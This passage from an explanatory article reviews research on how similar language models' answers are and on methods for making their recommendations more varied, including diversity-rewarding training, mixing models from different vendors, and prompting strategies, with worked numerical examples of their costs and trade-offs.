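The probabilities may not be necessary. In the same human ratings, just asking for five jokes scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers after the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of the gap came from putting the verbalized sampling instruction in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The plain request covered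 only 76% when it was put there too.

A manager should also be careful about treating the probabilities as advice. When Zhang and colleagues asked for American states, the average probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large training corpus. A list of databases with probabilities might therefore reflect how much people have written about each one more than how well it would suit the project. At best, the method undoes the sharpening and returns the shares to 60, 30 and 10%, even if A had its 60% only because it was fashionable.

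A model can also give everyone the same longer list. If every developer gets the same five databases, a sixth is no more likely to be recommended than before. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* criticizes some existing ways of adding variety for offering one type of creativity to all users with similar questions.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of this sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

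When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, though two versions from one company are the most likely to give matching answers.

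Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. They looked instead at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

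Counting ideas gives a clearer measure. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label them. A river appeared in 80.5%. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. The answers are very concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

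### Rewarding answers that are good and different

Ordinary tuning doesn't reward a model for varying its choice between equally good answers. If PostgreSQL and MySQL would both earn the top score, a model that always recommends PostgreSQL scores as well as one that alternates. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers a model learns from. The model writes several answers to each request, and a reward model (a program that stands in for human raters) scores them. The method then picks the most unusual of the high-scoring answers and the most common of the low-scoring ones, and trains the model to prefer the first to the second. In one test, models had to invent people, and the original model named them Astrid more than 10% of the time. The new method made the people's attributes up to 45.6% more varied than standard preference tuning did,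 without a loss of quality.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the score itself:

training score = quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

Suppose a model answers a request for a database four times, and the reward model scores quality from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Quality | Share of others that differ | Training score | Quality minus average | Training score minus average |
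|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| PostgreSQL | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| SQLite | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| A spreadsheet | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If the score measured only quality, training would boost PostgreSQL most. When the score also rewards variety, training boosts SQLite most and still discourages the spreadsheet. If SQLite later became the usual answer, PostgreSQL would get a larger boost than SQLite.

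Li and colleagues tested this method, which they call DARLING, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, a test in which another model (here GPT-4o) compares pairs of answers. The last column shows how many answers differ in meaning when a model gets the same request repeatedly.

| Training | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.6% | 2.95 |
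| Further tuning for quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Further tuning for quality and variety | 80.4% | 4.26 |

As expected, tuning for quality alone made the answers less varied. Tuning for variety as well made them more varied and raised their quality. Li and colleagues attribute the higher quality to the model exploring more during training. However, the judge was also a language model and may share the preferences of the models it judged.

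One of their examples is close to professional advice. When a user asked for the first shop to try for a leather wallet, the original model answered Amazon all four times. After the new training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. It is unclear whether those are better places to buy a wallet. The user had also asked for a single suggestion without the reasoning, but the retrained model added a long justification every time.

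GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that scores of this kind can rank a varied but worse model above a better one. Under the formula above, four identical answers of quality 0.9 would each score 0, because none differs from the others, while four different answers of quality 0.3 would each score 0.3.

A quality threshold reduces this danger. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), training rewards a model for variety only if its answer scores above a minimum set separately for each request. The model learns to answer in six numbered roles, each rewarded for differing from the role most similar to it. Users can turn the roles on when they want a range of answers and leave them off for factual questions such as Einstein's birthday. The model's average score on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points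 higher after this training.

However, the threshold depends on the reward model, and reward models have biases of their own. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of a large set of answers and found that reward models agreed with them less on answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model has learned raters' preference for the familiar, it may score a sound but little-known method below the threshold. Training for variety would then spread recommendations across established methods but still leave out the little-known one.

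### Whether a second vendor helps

Another simple remedy is for people to use models from different companies. Alemohammad and colleagues tested this with data from their citation experiment, in which eleven models chose papers from the same lists. They measured how much more the models' reference lists overlapped than randomly chosen ones would. Splitting requests equally among all eleven models left 72% of the average single model's excess overlap, and the best split they found left 55%.

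Mixing can only cancel preferences that the models don't share. Suppose 70% of each model's excess comes from preferences that all the models have and 30% from its own quirks. One model's favourite paper may be another's reject, so the quirks shrink as more models join, but the shared part stays the same:

excess left with L models = 70% + 30%/L

Two models leave 85%, three leave 80% and eleven leave 73%, close to what Alemohammad and colleagues found for the equal split. If the models had shared no preferences, eleven would have left only 9%.

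The best split did slightly better by using only the three models with the least concentrated choices and dropping the other eight. Giving everyone the single least concentrated model would have left 60%, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the best split (49 to 61%). So most of the gain came from choosing models with weaker preferences.

Mixing models may work better for software, where Codex and Claude Code often had different defaults. But a developer who consults several agents and follows the majority loses some of this benefit. If each of three agents independently recommends a product 70% of the time, that product wins the majority vote 78% of the time. Asking each agent for its reasons where they disagree would be more useful.

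### What to ask for instead

Suppose a model tells a furniture maker to differentiate its products, and the owner suspects that every furniture maker gets this answer.

The owner could ask for the strongest case against the advice. Models don't always comply, and Claude usually didn't in the small replication of the trendslop study. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a milder version, telling models to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then choose a different one. The models clearly moved away from the most common idea, whose share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. It is less clear that they found more ideas, because the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled.

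A persuasive case against good advice can also do harm. If the default advice is right for 80% of companies, the opposing argument helps more owners than it misleads only if it changes the minds of badly advised owners more than four times as often as those of well-advised owners. This may be hard because models are good at writing persuasive arguments for either side.

Asking for evidence of failure demands more of the model, which has to name companies that followed the advice and did badly. Few such cases are on record, and a model working from memory may invent some. The owner should therefore use a model that can search, and ask it for names and dates to check.

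The evidence for stating constraints is stronger. Details about a company sometimes reversed a model's strategic advice, and assigned topics made research proposals more varied. But the details probably have to be relevant to the choice, so the furniture maker's age and number of employees may not change the advice.

Asking under what conditions each strategy would be right helps because the owner may not know which facts matter. The owner learns what to find out, and the model doesn't have to guess the company's situation. The model could still favour the default by setting unreasonable conditions for the alternative, such as recommending low prices only to the lowest-cost producer in the country. Researchers could test for this with pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. They would ask for the conditions first, then check whether the model's recommendation changes with that fact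 and whether experienced strategists agree.

### What variety costs

Adding variety at random usually makes advice worse for the person receiving it. Suppose 70% of the people who ask for a database run web shops and need A, while 30% analyse data and need B, and none of them say which kind of work they do. The share who get what they need then depends on the advisor's policy for choosing between A and B.

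| Policy | One answer | Two answers, user picks the better |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommend A | 70% | 70% |
| Recommend A 70% of the time and B 30%, at random | 58% | 79% |
| List both and explain who needs which | 100% | 100% |

Random variety lowers the share of users who get a suitable answer by 12 percentage points if they see one answer, but raises it by nine if they see two and can tell which one suits them. GX-Chen and colleagues base a training method on the second case. They treat variety as a sensible response to not knowing what the user wants, and reward a set of answers according to how good its best answer is for each thing the user might want. This avoids rewarding bad answers merely for being different. The last policy is better still because it fits the advice to the user's situation. A model that first asked whether the database is for a shop or for analysis would do equally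 well.

Sometimes a narrow range of answers is correct. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that models produced efficient code more often than the varied human solutions in their training data would suggest, and few programmers would want slower code for variety. Training for variety can also have side effects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained models to match the spread of people's answers to survey questions. The models did this even on new questions about the same subject, but some lost creative ability. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that adjustments after pretraining may change only the wording of answers, which would make a model look more varied without adding alternatives.

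A profession still needs some people to use the less popular methods, so that others can compare them, and this does little harm when the methods are nearly equal. If one succeeds 70% of the time and another 68%, splitting users evenly between them lowers the average success rate by one percentage point. If the second succeeds only 40% of the time, the same split lowers the average by 15 points, and the people assigned to the weaker method would have good reason to object.
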